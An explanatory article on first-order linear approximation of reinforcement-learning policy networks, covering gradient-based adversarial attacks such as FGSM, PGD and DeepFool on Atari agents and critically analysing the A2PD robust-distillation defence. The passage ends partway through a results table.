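# Linear approximation of policy outputs, and when Jacobian norms predict adversarial vulnerability

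## What is a policy network, and what does it mean to linearise it?

A policy is a rule that maps what an agent observes to what it does next. In deep reinforcement learning, the rule is a neural network that takes in numbers describing the situation and outputs a score for each available action. The agent usually takes the action with the highest score. Linearising the network means replacing it, near one particular input, with the straight-line function that has the same value and slopes at that input. This function is much easier to analyse than the network, and it gives a quick estimate of which small change to the input would do most to make a different action score highest. Researchers have used that estimate to attack policies and to train more robust ones, and some treat the slopes as a measure of how vulnerable a policy is. These uses all depend on how far from the input the straight-line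 function remains a close match to the network.

### From a screen to a choice of action

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and reward. At each time step, the world is in some state, the agent takes an action and receives a numerical reward, and the world moves to a new state. Training aims for a high return, which is the sum of future rewards, usually with later rewards shrunk by a constant factor per step.

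The standard example is Atari. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained networks to play seven Atari 2600 games from the screen image, with the change in game score as the reward. They turned each 210 by 160 colour frame grey, shrank and cropped it to 84 by 84 pixels, and stacked the last four frames. A single frame cannot show which way a ball is travelling; four of them, as the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) explains, make movement visible to the network. The input is therefore 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 numbers. The output layer has one unit for each valid action, between 4 and 18 depending on the game. (Strictly, the stack is an observation and not the emulator's full internal state, but the literature often writes s for both.)

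The meaning of the scores depends on the training method. In the deep Q-network (DQN) of Mnih and colleagues, each output estimates an action's Q-value, the expected return from taking that action now and playing optimally afterwards. Other methods train the network to output a probability for each action. Such a network first computes unbounded numbers z, called logits, which the softmax function converts into probabilities, p(a) = exp(z(a)) / Σ exp(z(b)), where the sum is over all actions b. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to every logit doesn't change them.

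In each case, the gap is the chosen action's score minus a rival action's, and the choice changes when a gap falls below zero. Softmax preserves order, so the action with the highest logit also has the highest probability. The slopes of logits and probabilities differ greatly, however, as a small calculation below will show.

### What the attacker may change

Here, the attacker adds a perturbation δ to the observation and changes nothing else. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) formalise this in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. The agent acts on the altered observation, but the environment's next state depends on that action and the true state. The paper gives the example of a car that hits a wall because it steers by a faulty GPS reading. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes these observation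 attacks from attacks on the environment's dynamics, where an attacker applies forces or changes physical parameters.

Without a limit on δ the problem is trivial, because the attacker could replace the whole screen. The size of δ, in some stated norm, therefore may not exceed ε. The three common norms are ℓ∞, the largest change to any single input; ℓ2, the Euclidean length; and ℓ1, the sum of the absolute changes. A value of ε cannot be interpreted without knowing the norm, because the same perturbation can have a very different size in each. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, one grey level of an 8-bit image is 1/255, or about 0.004. Shifting all 28,224 Atari inputs by one grey level gives a perturbation of size 0.004 in ℓ∞, 0.66 in ℓ2 and 111 in ℓ1.

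Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has the network's weights and can compute its gradients. A black-box attacker has neither, and typically attacks a substitute network in the hope that the same perturbation will also work on the target.

### The Taylor expansion and what it leaves out

The function f(x) = x² has slope 2 at x = 1, so its first-order Taylor expansion there predicts f(1 + h) ≈ 1 + 2h. The true value is 1 + 2h + h², so the truncation error is h². For a step of 0.1, the error is 0.01, which hardly matters next to the predicted change of 0.2. For a step of 1, the error is 1, which is too large to ignore because it is half the predicted change of 2.

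Atari networks behave somewhat differently because their hidden units are rectifiers, which output max(0, x). A network of rectifiers consists of linear pieces that meet at creases. The expansion is exact within one piece but can be wrong as soon as a step crosses a crease. For example, the slope of max(0, x) at x = −0.1 is zero, so the expansion predicts that no step h will change the output. This is correct up to h = 0.1 and false for larger steps, and the slope at the starting point doesn't indicate where the crease is.

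With 28,224 inputs there is a slope for each. The slopes of one output together form its input gradient, written ∇Q(s, a) for a Q-value. Stack the input gradients of all outputs as rows and the result is the Jacobian, which for a game with six actions is a matrix of 6 by 28,224 entries. The expansion of an action score then reads

Q(s + δ, a) = Q(s, a) + ∇Q(s, a) · δ + R(a, δ)

The dot product multiplies each input's change by its slope and adds up the results. R is the truncation error, and each action has its own. The error in the linear approximation of the gap between two actions' scores is therefore the difference between their truncation errors. Ignoring it is safe only if the two errors are nearly equal or both small.

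The choice of score to expand also matters. Suppose an agent has two actions and a logit gap of 6, so that the preferred action has probability 0.9975, and suppose the gap falls by exactly 1 for each unit of movement in some direction. Expanding the logits correctly predicts a tie after 6 units. The probability has a slope of only p(1 − p) ≈ 0.0025 at the starting point, so expanding it puts the tie about 200 units away, more than thirty times the true distance. Q-values do not flatten out in this way, but they scale with the rewards, so a steep Q-gradient in a game with large returns may come with equally large gaps between actions.

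### Attacks that follow the gradient

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) relies entirely on the expansion. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced it for image classifiers. Training reduces the loss J, which is large when the classifier is wrong. The attacker takes the gradient of J and moves every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises J, so the perturbation is δ = ε · sign(∇J). If the loss were linear, no other perturbation within the same ℓ∞ budget could raise it further.

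Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps of this kind, recomputes the gradient after each, and moves the result back inside the budget whenever a step leaves it. This lets it follow a bend, which one long straight step can't do. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran both attacks on the same CIFAR-10 network, a classifier of small colour photographs, with changes of up to 8 grey levels out of 255. Accuracy was 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM and 45.8% under 20-step PGD. The network already had some protection, and the ten-point gap between the attacks is a rough measure of what a single linear step missed.

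That protection came from adversarial training, which means training on inputs perturbed to be as harmful as possible within the budget. This is a min-max problem, in which the attacker picks δ to maximise the loss and training adjusts the weights to minimise that maximum. Using FGSM to pick δ amounts to linearising the maximisation. Goodfellow and colleagues did this on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and cut the error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues later found that with large ε, networks trained on FGSM learn to fit that attack and are not robust to PGD. With small ε, the loss was often linear enough for the two attacks to find similar examples. Policies proved harder to protect, and in Zhang and colleagues' experiments a Pong agent attacked on half its training frames still lost 21–0 under ten-step PGD.

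### Where the linear view came from

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) used a general-purpose optimiser to search for the smallest change that would make a network mislabel an image. They found a barely visible one for every sample in every network they studied. On MNIST, distortions of about 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to zero, whereas about half the digits were still classified correctly after random noise with a standard deviation of 1 had made them hardly readable. Their explanation, the first for adversarial examples, did not rely on linearity. They suggested that the examples sit in improbable "pockets", scattered densely through the input space much as the rational numbers are among the reals.

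They also computed the most that each layer of a network could amplify a perturbation. Multiplying these limits gives a Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on how much the output can change per unit of input change. For the eight convolutional and fully connected layers of the image classifier AlexNet, their figures multiply to roughly 790,000. They noted that a small constant would rule out adversarial examples, but a large one does not prove that any exist.

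Goodfellow and colleagues argued the opposite, that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Their argument starts from a linear score w · x with n inputs and weights of average size m. Moving every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the score by εmn. The perturbation's ℓ∞ size stays at ε regardless of the number of inputs, but its effect on the score grows with n. For the Atari inputs, with ε at one grey level, the score changes by about 111m. If all the weights have the same magnitude, moving each input by ε with a random sign would typically change the score by only 0.66m, 168 times less. This is why random noise does much less damage than a perturbation in a chosen direction. Goodfellow and colleagues added that rectifier networks are built to behave in very linear ways because that makes them easier to train.

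Their evidence was suggestive. FGSM with ε = 0.25 fooled a shallow linear classifier on 99.9% of MNIST digits and a deeper network on 89.4%. When they moved one digit further and further along the FGSM direction, the ten logits traced clearly piecewise linear curves. But that plot follows a single digit, and 0.25 is a quarter of the pixel range. The error rates also give limited support for linearity, because a successful FGSM attack shows only that the gradient pointed in a harmful direction. This can happen even when the expansion badly misjudges how far the scores will move.

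In 2016, *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* called the linear explanation "currently generally accepted" but offered a different one. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) pointed out that linear classifiers do not always suffer from adversarial examples. According to the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), small perturbations can flip a linear classifier when the score |w · x| is much smaller than the length of w. High dimension makes this condition easy to satisfy but does not guarantee it. Goodfellow later co-wrote *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), which emphasises geometry instead. It proves that, for a synthetic dataset, any classifier with a given error rate must have errors close to typical points. *How many dimensions are required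 to find an adversarial example?* (2023) notes that this account and the linear one can both be true, and the linear one is still in use. *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports that FGSM added about 1.0 to 1.5 metres to the average trajectory error of driving models, by similar amounts for two quite different architectures, and attributes this to local linearity that both share. The similar increases make that explanation reasonable, but they cannot confirm it on their own.

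### The attack reaches Atari policies

Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, applied FGSM to reinforcement learning. A game frame has no correct label, and so no obvious loss to increase, so they treated the policy's own top action as correct. *Gimitest* (2026), which presents a testing tool, describes this as assuming that the attacked policy is optimal. DQN takes the action with the largest Q-value, and because that choice is constant almost everywhere, its gradient is zero there. To get a usable gradient, Huang and colleagues passed the Q-values through a softmax, for the attack only. The gradient of the resulting loss is a weighted sum of the gradients of all the gaps between the top action and its rivals, with most weight on the highest-scoring rivals, so the attack doesn't have to target a single rival.

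They trained policies for Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders using DQN, TRPO and A3C. TRPO and A3C train action probabilities directly. For each game and algorithm, they started five policies from different random weights, kept at most three of the best, and averaged the return over ten games. They attacked with ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 budgets, scaled to match one another.

In many cases an ℓ∞ budget of 0.001 cut the return by half or more. The ℓ1 attack did the most damage for a given ε. At ε = 0.001 it can turn about 28 of the 28,224 inputs from black to white, and in one Pong example it added a fake ball below the real one. Attacks built on a different policy for the same game did less harm, and attacks built on a policy from a different training algorithm did even less, but for most games even these lowered the return significantly. DQN policies seemed the most fragile, but that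 ranking is tentative because each pairing had at most three policies, and some had only one.

A perturbation of 0.001 is about a quarter of one grey level, so rounding the attacked image to ordinary 8-bit values would erase it. An attacker would have to write directly into the network's input. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues used ten-step PGD with changes of up to one full grey level, which is large enough to survive rounding. A plain DQN agent went from winning Pong 21–0 to losing it 21–0.

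Both attacks are still standard tests. Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) include FGSM and PGD among the three attacks in *RoAd-RL*, a benchmark for attacks on policies and defences against them, and credit Huang and colleagues with the first systematic demonstration of such attacks. They conclude that no universally effective defence has emerged, and in their tests some common defences did more harm than the attacks they were meant to stop.

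## What does the linear approximation say about the worst perturbation?

To change the agent's choice, an attacker has to push one of the gaps below zero. If the scores were linear, the smallest perturbation that does this could be calculated exactly from only the gap, its gradient and the norm used to measure the budget.

### The largest drop within a budget

Let G be the gap between the chosen action's score and one rival's. Subtracting the two actions' expansions, and ignoring the truncation errors, gives

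G(s + δ) ≈ G(s) + g · δ

where g is the gap's input gradient, that is, the chosen action's gradient minus the rival's. The attacker wants g · δ to be as negative as possible.

Under an ℓ∞ budget, each input can move independently by up to ε. Input i contributes gᵢδᵢ to the change in the gap. This contribution is lowest, at −ε|gᵢ|, when the input moves by ε against the sign of its slope. The gap therefore falls by at most ε‖g‖₁, the sum of ε|gᵢ| over all inputs. The perturbation δ = −ε · sign(g) achieves this, and is the FGSM step applied to a gap instead of a loss.

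Under an ℓ2 limit of ε, moving one input further leaves less room to move the others. The dot product g · δ equals the product of the two vectors' lengths and the cosine of the angle between them, so its lowest value is −ε‖g‖₂. The attacker reaches this value by moving directly against the gradient, with δ = −εg/‖g‖₂, which moves each input in proportion to its slope. Under an ℓ1 limit of ε, the attacker does best to change only the steepest input, and the drop is ε times the largest |gᵢ|.

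In all three cases the drop is ε times the dual norm of the gradient. Hölder's inequality extends this to any ℓp budget with p ≥ 1, where the dual norm is ℓq with 1/p + 1/q = 1. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) and *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2019) derive the same result for the training loss. The second paper adds that the result is exact only for infinitesimal budgets and that higher-order terms may dominate for finite ones. A separate problem with using the loss is that its gradient can almost vanish when the network is confident.

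The formulas help explain why the ℓ1 attack did the most damage in the Atari experiments of Huang and colleagues. They matched the perturbation budgets by allowing ε in ℓ∞, ε√d in ℓ2 and εd in ℓ1, where d is the number of inputs. The first-order effects are then ε‖g‖₁, ε√d‖g‖₂ and εd‖g‖∞, where g is now the gradient of the loss. These are equal if all entries of g have the same magnitude, and otherwise they increase in that order. The argument is weakened somewhat because pixels can't go past black or white. A linear approximation is also hard to trust when a pixel changes from one extreme to the other.

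### The first-order radius

The linear estimate of the gap reaches zero when ε‖g‖\* = G(s), where ‖·‖\* is the dual norm. The first-order radius is therefore

r = G(s) / ‖g‖\*

Each rival has its own radius. The smallest one is the estimate for the state, because the attacker needs only one rival to overtake.

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) uses this formula to attack image classifiers. The algorithm computes the radius for every rival class, moves the image to the nearest linearised boundary, recomputes the gradients there, and repeats until the label changes. On the ImageNet classifier GoogLeNet, the perturbation's ℓ2 norm averaged 0.19% of the image's, compared with 4.7% for FGSM. That comparison favours DeepFool, since FGSM is designed for ℓ∞ budgets and had to use an ε large enough to fool 90% of the images. DeepFool's search is greedy, so it may miss smaller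 perturbations.

The radius from a single linearisation is only an estimate, and it can be too large or too small. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) shows how to turn it into a guarantee. The change in a gap along a path is the sum of the changes over its small steps, so it can't exceed the path's length times the largest dual norm of the gradient along the way. Hein and Andriushchenko therefore divide the gap by the largest dual norm anywhere within a distance R of the input. The choice cannot change within the resulting distance or R, whichever is smaller. For linear scores, this guarantee equals the first-order radius. For a network, it is hard to bound the gradient over a whole region. Hein and Andriushchenko did this for kernel methods and for networks with one hidden layer, and noted that the computation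 grows rapidly with more layers.

### An example with three actions

Suppose a policy has two inputs and three actions, with scores

z₁ = 1 + 2x₁ − x₂

z₂ = 0.4 − x₁ + x₂

z₃ = 0.1 − 3x₁ + 2x₂

At the state (0, 0) the scores are 1, 0.4 and 0.1, so the agent takes the first action and the second is the runner-up.

| Rival | Gap | Gradient of the gap | ℓ∞ radius | ℓ2 radius | ℓ1 radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
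| Action 2 | 0.6 | (3, −2) | 0.6/5 = 0.12 | 0.6/√13 ≈ 0.166 | 0.6/3 = 0.2 |
| Action 3 | 0.9 | (5, −3) | 0.9/8 = 0.1125 | 0.9/√34 ≈ 0.154 | 0.9/5 = 0.18 |

Under an ℓ∞ budget, the third-placed action overtakes the top action before the runner-up does, because its gap is 1.5 times as large but closes 1.6 times as fast.

With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, the worst perturbation is (−0.1, +0.1). The scores become 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6, so the first action still leads both others by 0.1. With a budget of 0.115, they become 0.655, 0.63 and 0.675, and the agent switches to the third action. Checking only the runner-up would have made the state look safe up to 0.12. These figures are exact because the scores are linear, and curvature would change them.

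In this example, both gap gradients have the same signs, so one perturbation is the worst for both rivals. This is unlikely with thousands of inputs, and Goodfellow and colleagues noted that a single perturbation usually can't align with the weights of every class at once. The attacker then has to choose a rival, and the radii show which one is closest.

The formula also ignores the limits on pixel values. A black pixel cannot get darker, so on a mostly black game screen much of the perturbation −ε · sign(g) may be impossible. For linear scores, this can only make the true distance larger than the radius. Hein and Andriushchenko give a fast method for finding the best first-order perturbation that respects the pixel limits.

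### Why the size of the gradient is not enough

Multiplying all three scores by ten also multiplies every entry of the Jacobian, and any norm of it, by ten. The gaps become 6 and 9, and their gradients become (30, −20) and (50, −30). The ℓ∞ radii are still 0.12 and 0.1125, and the policy still picks the same action in every state. Multiplying a game's rewards by ten scales the true Q-values in this way. Two agents can therefore behave identically while their Jacobian norms differ by a factor of ten, so a raw norm means little without the gap.

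The gap is just as uninformative without the gradient. *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks* (Seguin, Ndirango and colleagues, 2021) compares standard and adversarially trained versions of the same CIFAR-10 classifier. The adversarially trained networks had much smaller logit gaps, many close to zero, yet they kept 41.5% accuracy under attack while the standard networks fell to 0%. If the first-order radius is a reasonable guide here, adversarial training must have reduced the gradients even more than the gaps. Within an adversarially trained network, however, images with larger gaps were much more likely to stay correctly classified under attack. Gaps therefore seem more useful for comparing inputs to one network than for comparing networks.

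### Random noise and worst-case noise

If each input moves up or down by ε at random, most of the effects on the gap cancel. The signs are independent, so the variances add, and the standard deviation of the total change is ε‖g‖₂. An attacker who chooses every sign can change the gap by ε‖g‖₁, which is ‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂ times the typical random change.

The ratio is largest when all d slopes have the same size, where it equals √d, the factor of 168 already given for an Atari input. If only one input affects the gap, the ratio is 1, and a random perturbation with the right sign does as much damage as the attacker's. Between these extremes, Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) proved in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* that for a gradient pointing in a random direction, the ratio approaches about 0.8√d as d grows, or 134 for Atari. Under an ℓ2 budget, the ratio is √d for any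 gradient, because a random direction in d dimensions has on average 1/d of its squared length along any given line.

The same cancellation makes training on random noise a poor defense against attacks. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit classifier on images with ε randomly added to or subtracted from each pixel. The classifier still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM examples, compared with 89.4% for a network with no protection.

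The factor √d also describes, up to a constant, how much larger random noise must be than a worst-case perturbation to change a decision. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) considered a linear classifier with 2,500 inputs, for which √d is 50. The random noise had to be at least 15 times as large as the worst-case perturbation. Part of the difference between 15 and 50 arises because the noise had to flip the decision in only 1% of random draws, and the most harmful 1% of draws move the output much further toward the decision boundary than a typical draw does.

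Deep image classifiers follow the pattern closely. Franceschi and colleagues fitted the constant on a linear digit classifier, and the same value accurately predicted how much random noise VGG-19, a deep ImageNet network, could tolerate in every norm they tested. Rounding an image to fewer grey levels acts much like adding random noise, and most images kept their label when rounded to 3 bits.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, picked m random directions in the d-dimensional input space and searched for the worst perturbation that combines only those directions. For linear scores, its ℓ2 size should be about √(d/m) times that of the unrestricted worst case, so an attacker limited to 1% of the directions would need a perturbation only about ten times as large. Across 1,000 images, the average for VGG-19 was within 4% of the √(d/m) prediction, and the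 average for a small CIFAR-10 network was within 10%.

These experiments support the √d rule, but they are weaker evidence for the first-order radius. They show that the boundary between two classes is nearly flat around the point where the worst perturbation crosses it. The scores could still change nonlinearly between the original image and that point, in which case the gradient at the original image would give the wrong distance to the boundary. The experiments also tested only image classifiers, not policies.

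### Continuous actions and matrix norms

A robot controller usually outputs a vector of numbers, such as one torque per motor, so it has no rival actions or gaps. An attacker wants to lower the total reward, but solving directly for the perturbation that does this requires a known, differentiable model of the environment and its rewards. *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks* (2024) describes the usual substitute. At each time step, the attacker looks for the perturbation that changes the action vector most, but the largest change isn't necessarily the most harmful.

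To first order, a perturbation δ to the policy's input changes the action vector by Jδ, where J is the policy's Jacobian. If the ℓ2 norm of δ is at most ε, the maximum length of this change is ε times the spectral norm of J, the largest factor by which J can stretch a vector. According to *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), ℓ2 budgets are often preferred for tasks whose inputs are physical measurements, and ℓ∞ budgets are common for images.

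If the three formulas in the example were motor commands, J would have the rows (2, −1), (−1, 1) and (−3, 2), and its spectral norm would be about 4.46. An ℓ2 budget of 0.1 could then move the command vector by up to 0.446. The worst direction is roughly (0.84, −0.54) or its opposite. The norm again has to be compared with something, in this case the range of commands the motors accept. A change of 0.446 is large if they accept commands from −1 to 1 and negligible if they accept values in the hundreds.

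Finding the spectral norm of a large Jacobian usually takes an iterative search for the worst direction. The Frobenius norm is easier to compute because it is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. It is never smaller than the spectral norm, so ε times the Frobenius norm is an upper bound on the first-order change. In the example, the Frobenius norm is 4.47, almost the same as the spectral norm, because the three rows lie nearly along one line. If the rows were perpendicular and equally long, it would exceed the spectral norm by a factor equal to the square root of the number of outputs, about 4.2 for 18 outputs. The Frobenius norm divided by √d is also the root-mean-square change in the output when the input moves one unit in a random direction.

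Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018), in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, connected the Frobenius norm back to gaps. They proved that the first-order ℓ2 radius is at least

(smallest gap) / (√2 · ‖J‖F)

where ‖J‖F is the Frobenius norm of the logits' Jacobian. The √2 appears because a gap's gradient is the difference between two rows of J, and the length of that difference is at most √2 times the Frobenius norm. In the three-action example the bound is 0.6/(1.414 × 4.47) ≈ 0.095, while the actual radius is 0.154.

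The bound can be far looser when the scores share a common trend. Adding 10x₁ to all three scores leaves every gap and every radius unchanged, but raises the Frobenius norm to 16.7 and lowers the bound to 0.025. Q-values are likely to have such trends, because in many games some feature of the screen, such as the number of lives left, affects the expected return about equally for every action. This makes each row of the Jacobian larger without making it easier for another action's score to exceed the top one.

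## How was the expansion used to train robust policies without attacks?

The linear estimate of a gap under attack is G(s) − ε‖g‖\*, the gap minus the most that a perturbation can take away from it. A training method can keep this estimate positive for larger budgets by making the gaps large and their gradients small, without constructing attacks. *Defending Adversarial Attacks without Adversarial Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Qu, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) introduced a method for Atari policies based on this reasoning. A revised preprint later that year called it A2PD, short for adversary agnostic policy distillation. The journal version, *Adversary Agnostic Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, appeared in *IEEE Transactions on Neural Networks and Learning Systems* in 2023.

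They objected to adversarial training because generating attacks takes a lot of computation and a policy trained against one attack may fail against another. Mądry and colleagues' results with FGSM-trained classifiers give some support to the second objection.

### Copying a teacher

Policy distillation trains one network, the student, to imitate another, the teacher, which has already learned the task by reinforcement learning. The teacher plays the game, and its recorded observations and outputs become the student's training set. The usual distillation loss measures the difference between the two networks' outputs. The student can be smaller than the teacher and sometimes earns a higher reward.

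Earlier researchers made distillation robust by adding an attacker. RS-DQN, which Qu and colleagues compare with their own method, perturbs each recorded state during training to push the student's output as far as possible from the teacher's output on the clean state. Their method, A2PD, omits this search, and its loss uses only the teacher's top action, aᵀ, not the scores of the other actions.

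The paper calls the probability a policy gives an action a "prescription". The prescription gap is the student's probability for aᵀ minus its probability for a rival action. This is the gap from the previous sections, computed from probabilities.

### Two expansions and one assumption

The derivation expands the two probabilities separately:

π(s + δ, aᵀ) = π(s, aᵀ) + δ · ∇π(s, aᵀ) + ω₁

π(s + δ, a) = π(s, a) + δ · ∇π(s, a) + ω₂

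Here π is the student's probability, and ω₁ and ω₂ are the truncation errors. Subtracting the second line from the first gives

G(s + δ) = G(s) + δ · ∇G(s) + (ω₁ − ω₂)

Qu and colleagues then assume, "for ease of analysis", that ω₁ − ω₂ = 0. They offer no argument for this, and a network's structure doesn't force the two errors to match. Under this assumption, the worst case within the budget is G(s) plus the smallest possible value of δ · ∇G(s). The defender controls the network but not δ, so Qu and colleagues conclude that training should increase G(s) and reduce the norm of ∇G(s).

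The conclusion follows from the assumption and agrees with the first-order formula. The formula is more specific than the advice because it gives both the norm to shrink (the dual of the attacker's) and its weight relative to the gap (ε). A2PD uses a weight chosen by experiment and the ℓ2 norm, although the formula gives ℓ1 for an ℓ∞ budget.

The paper also cites a bound on how much expected return the policy can lose under attack, based on how much the attack can change the policy's choices. This bound is the reason for protecting the action at each state, but how tightly it limits the loss over a whole episode is a separate question.

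### The two parts of the loss

The student minimises

L = L_gap + β · L_grad

where β sets the strength of the gradient penalty. Write p for the student's probability of the teacher's action. The rivals share the remaining 1 − p, and q(a) = π(s, a)/(1 − p) is rival a's fraction of that remainder. The first part of the loss is then

L_gap = −p^η · H(q), with H(q) = −Σ q(a) log q(a)

The exponent η is 1/3 in the experiments. H is the entropy of the rivals' shares, which is largest when all rivals are equally likely and zero when one rival holds the entire remainder. Minimising L_gap therefore raises p and evens out the rivals. The paper's rationale for evening them out is that the attacker needs only one strong rival, and spreading the remainder evenly makes the strongest rival as weak as possible.

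Suppose there are six actions and p = 0.5. If each of the other five actions has probability 0.1, then H = log 5 ≈ 1.61, L_gap ≈ −1.28 and every gap is 0.4. If one of them has probability 0.46 and the other four have 0.01 each, H falls to 0.39, L_gap rises to −0.31 and the smallest gap is 0.04. Cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, depends only on p, so it is the same in both cases.

Earlier work on classifiers had already introduced this part of the loss. *Complement Objective Training* (2019) introduced the entropy term, with the conjecture that spreading probability evenly across the wrong classes leaves none likely enough to "challenge" the right one. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Guided Complement Entropy*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2019) then multiplied this term by a power of the correct class's probability. Their formula equals L_gap up to a constant factor,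 and their robustness experiments also used an exponent of 1/3. Neither A2PD preprint cites their paper, although it includes tests of this loss without a gradient penalty.

The second part of A2PD's loss is

L_grad = ‖∇ₛL_gap‖

the length of the input gradient of L_gap. The paper writes it as a Frobenius norm, but L_gap is a single number, so its Jacobian has one row and the Frobenius norm is simply the ℓ2 norm of that row. The idea of penalising input gradients goes back to Drucker and Le Cun's "double backpropagation", which they proposed in the early 1990s to improve generalisation.

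Qu and colleagues also justify the penalty by noting that most attacks follow the gradient, so a smaller gradient gives the attacker less to work with. This benefit is weaker than the one in the derivation because harmful perturbations may still exist and only be harder to find by following the gradient, which is why gradient-based tests can mislead.

### What the two theorems prove

Theorem 1 concerns the clean state. Fix p at some value C. Minimising L_gap then means maximising the entropy of the rivals, which happens when each has probability (1 − C)/(|A| − 1), where |A| is the number of actions. All the gaps are then equal to

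(|A| · C − 1)/(|A| − 1)

and this is positive whenever C > 1/|A|. With six actions and C = 0.5, the formula gives the 0.4 of the example above.

The proof is correct for a fully minimised loss, but not for a loss that has only decreased. Suppose there are four actions, p = 0.4, and the rivals have probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0. Changing the rivals to 0.33, 0.135 and 0.135 raises their entropy from 0.69 to 1.00, so the loss falls. But the strongest rival's probability has also risen, which shrinks the smallest gap from 0.1 to 0.07. This is probably a minor problem in practice, since training keeps pushing the rivals towards equal probabilities, but real training stops before it reaches the minimum.

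Theorem 2 is the claim about attacks. It states that once L_gap is minimised, minimising L_grad guarantees an improvement in robustness. The proof expands the loss itself:

L_gap(s + δ) = L_gap(s) + δ · ∇L_gap(s) + ω

It assumes ω is small enough to ignore. If the gradient is also small, the loss under attack stays close to its minimum, and by Theorem 1 the gaps stay large.

This assumption is stronger than the earlier one, because the derivation needed two errors to cancel, whereas the theorem needs a single error to be negligible over the whole budget. It is also awkward here. As training drives the gradient towards zero, the first-order term vanishes and ω becomes the entire change in the loss, so the better the penalty works, the more the result depends on the term that the proof discards. "Guarantee" is too strong a word for such a theorem. The wording in the journal abstract is slightly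 more careful, since it attaches the guarantee to the larger gap, which "hence improves" robustness.

### The penalty acts on a different gradient

The derivation requires the gradient of each gap to be small, but the method penalises the gradient of L_gap. A policy with 18 actions has 17 gaps at each state, each with its own gradient. L_gap combines the probabilities into one number, so its gradient is a weighted sum in which large contributions can cancel. If every gap is flat, the loss is flat too, but the loss can also be flat when some gaps are not.

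A policy with one input x and three actions shows this. Let the logits be log 2, 10x and −10x. At x = 0 the probabilities are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, so the policy takes the first action, and suppose the teacher does too. A small increase in x raises the second action's probability and lowers the third's by the same amount. To first order, p doesn't change, and neither does the entropy, because it is at its maximum. The gradient of L_gap and the penalty are therefore both exactly zero. Yet the gap between the first and second actions falls at a rate of 2.5 per unit of x, and the policy switches to the second action at x ≈ 0.07. With 1,000 in place of 10, the policy would switch at x ≈ 0.0007, and the penalty at x = 0 would still be zero.

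In the same example, Theorem 2 leaves out the rise in L_gap from −0.55 to −0.38 between x = 0 and the switch. The first-order expansion predicts no rise, so ω accounts for all of it.

It is less clear how much this matters for a trained student. The cancellation is exact only at x = 0. At x = 0.01 the loss already has a slope of about 0.9, so a training set with many nearby states would partly expose the weakness. Confident students have some further protection, because no rival can overtake if p stays above 0.5 everywhere within the budget, and the penalty does restrain the slope of p when the rivals are nearly equal. But the entropy term pushes the rivals towards equality at the training states, and the penalty is least informative about individual gaps when the rivals are equal.

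The method fails when there are only two actions. The single rival action always has all the remaining probability, so q = 1, log q = 0 and L_gap is zero for every p, even when the student gives the wrong action a higher probability. The gradient is also zero, so the student learns nothing. This problem didn't arise in the experiments because Atari games have at least three actions.

Another difficulty with using probabilities is that a student can lower its loss by becoming more confident or by becoming more robust, and you cannot tell which has happened from the loss value. Suppose the top action has logit 6 − x and two rivals have logit 0, so that they tie at x = 6. Doubling all the logits leaves the tie at x = 6, but it raises p at x = 0 from 0.995 to 0.99999 and cuts the gradient of L_gap by a factor of about 200. Both parts of the loss improve, but the policy is exactly as easy to fool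 as before.

### Results on five Atari games

Qu and colleagues tested the method on Freeway, Bank Heist, Pong, Boxing and Road Runner. The teacher for each game was a Rainbow agent, which combines several improvements to DQN. They trained each one on 4 million frames, which took 12 to 40 hours on one graphics card. They then recorded 100,000 pairs of states and teacher prescriptions, using 90% to train the student and the rest to test it. The student had the simpler architecture of the original DQN.

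The first preprint attacked the students with PGD of 4, 10 and 20 steps. The revision used PGD with budgets of 1/255 and 3/255, and added FGSM and JSMA, an attack that uses the Jacobian to find a few influential pixels and changes only those. The comparison results for RS-DQN and for SA-DQN, the robust DQN of Zhang and colleagues, came from published work.

The table gives average rewards from the first preprint, with the student's averaged over 15 episodes. The figures for the teacher and plain DQN are calculated from the percentage changes the paper reports. Plain DQN here is the unprotected agent from the SA-DQN study.

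| Policy | Attack | Pong | Bank Heist | Road Runner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow teacher | None | 21.0 | about 1,603 | about 41,460 |
| A2PD student | None | 21.0 | 1,614.7 | 16,013 |
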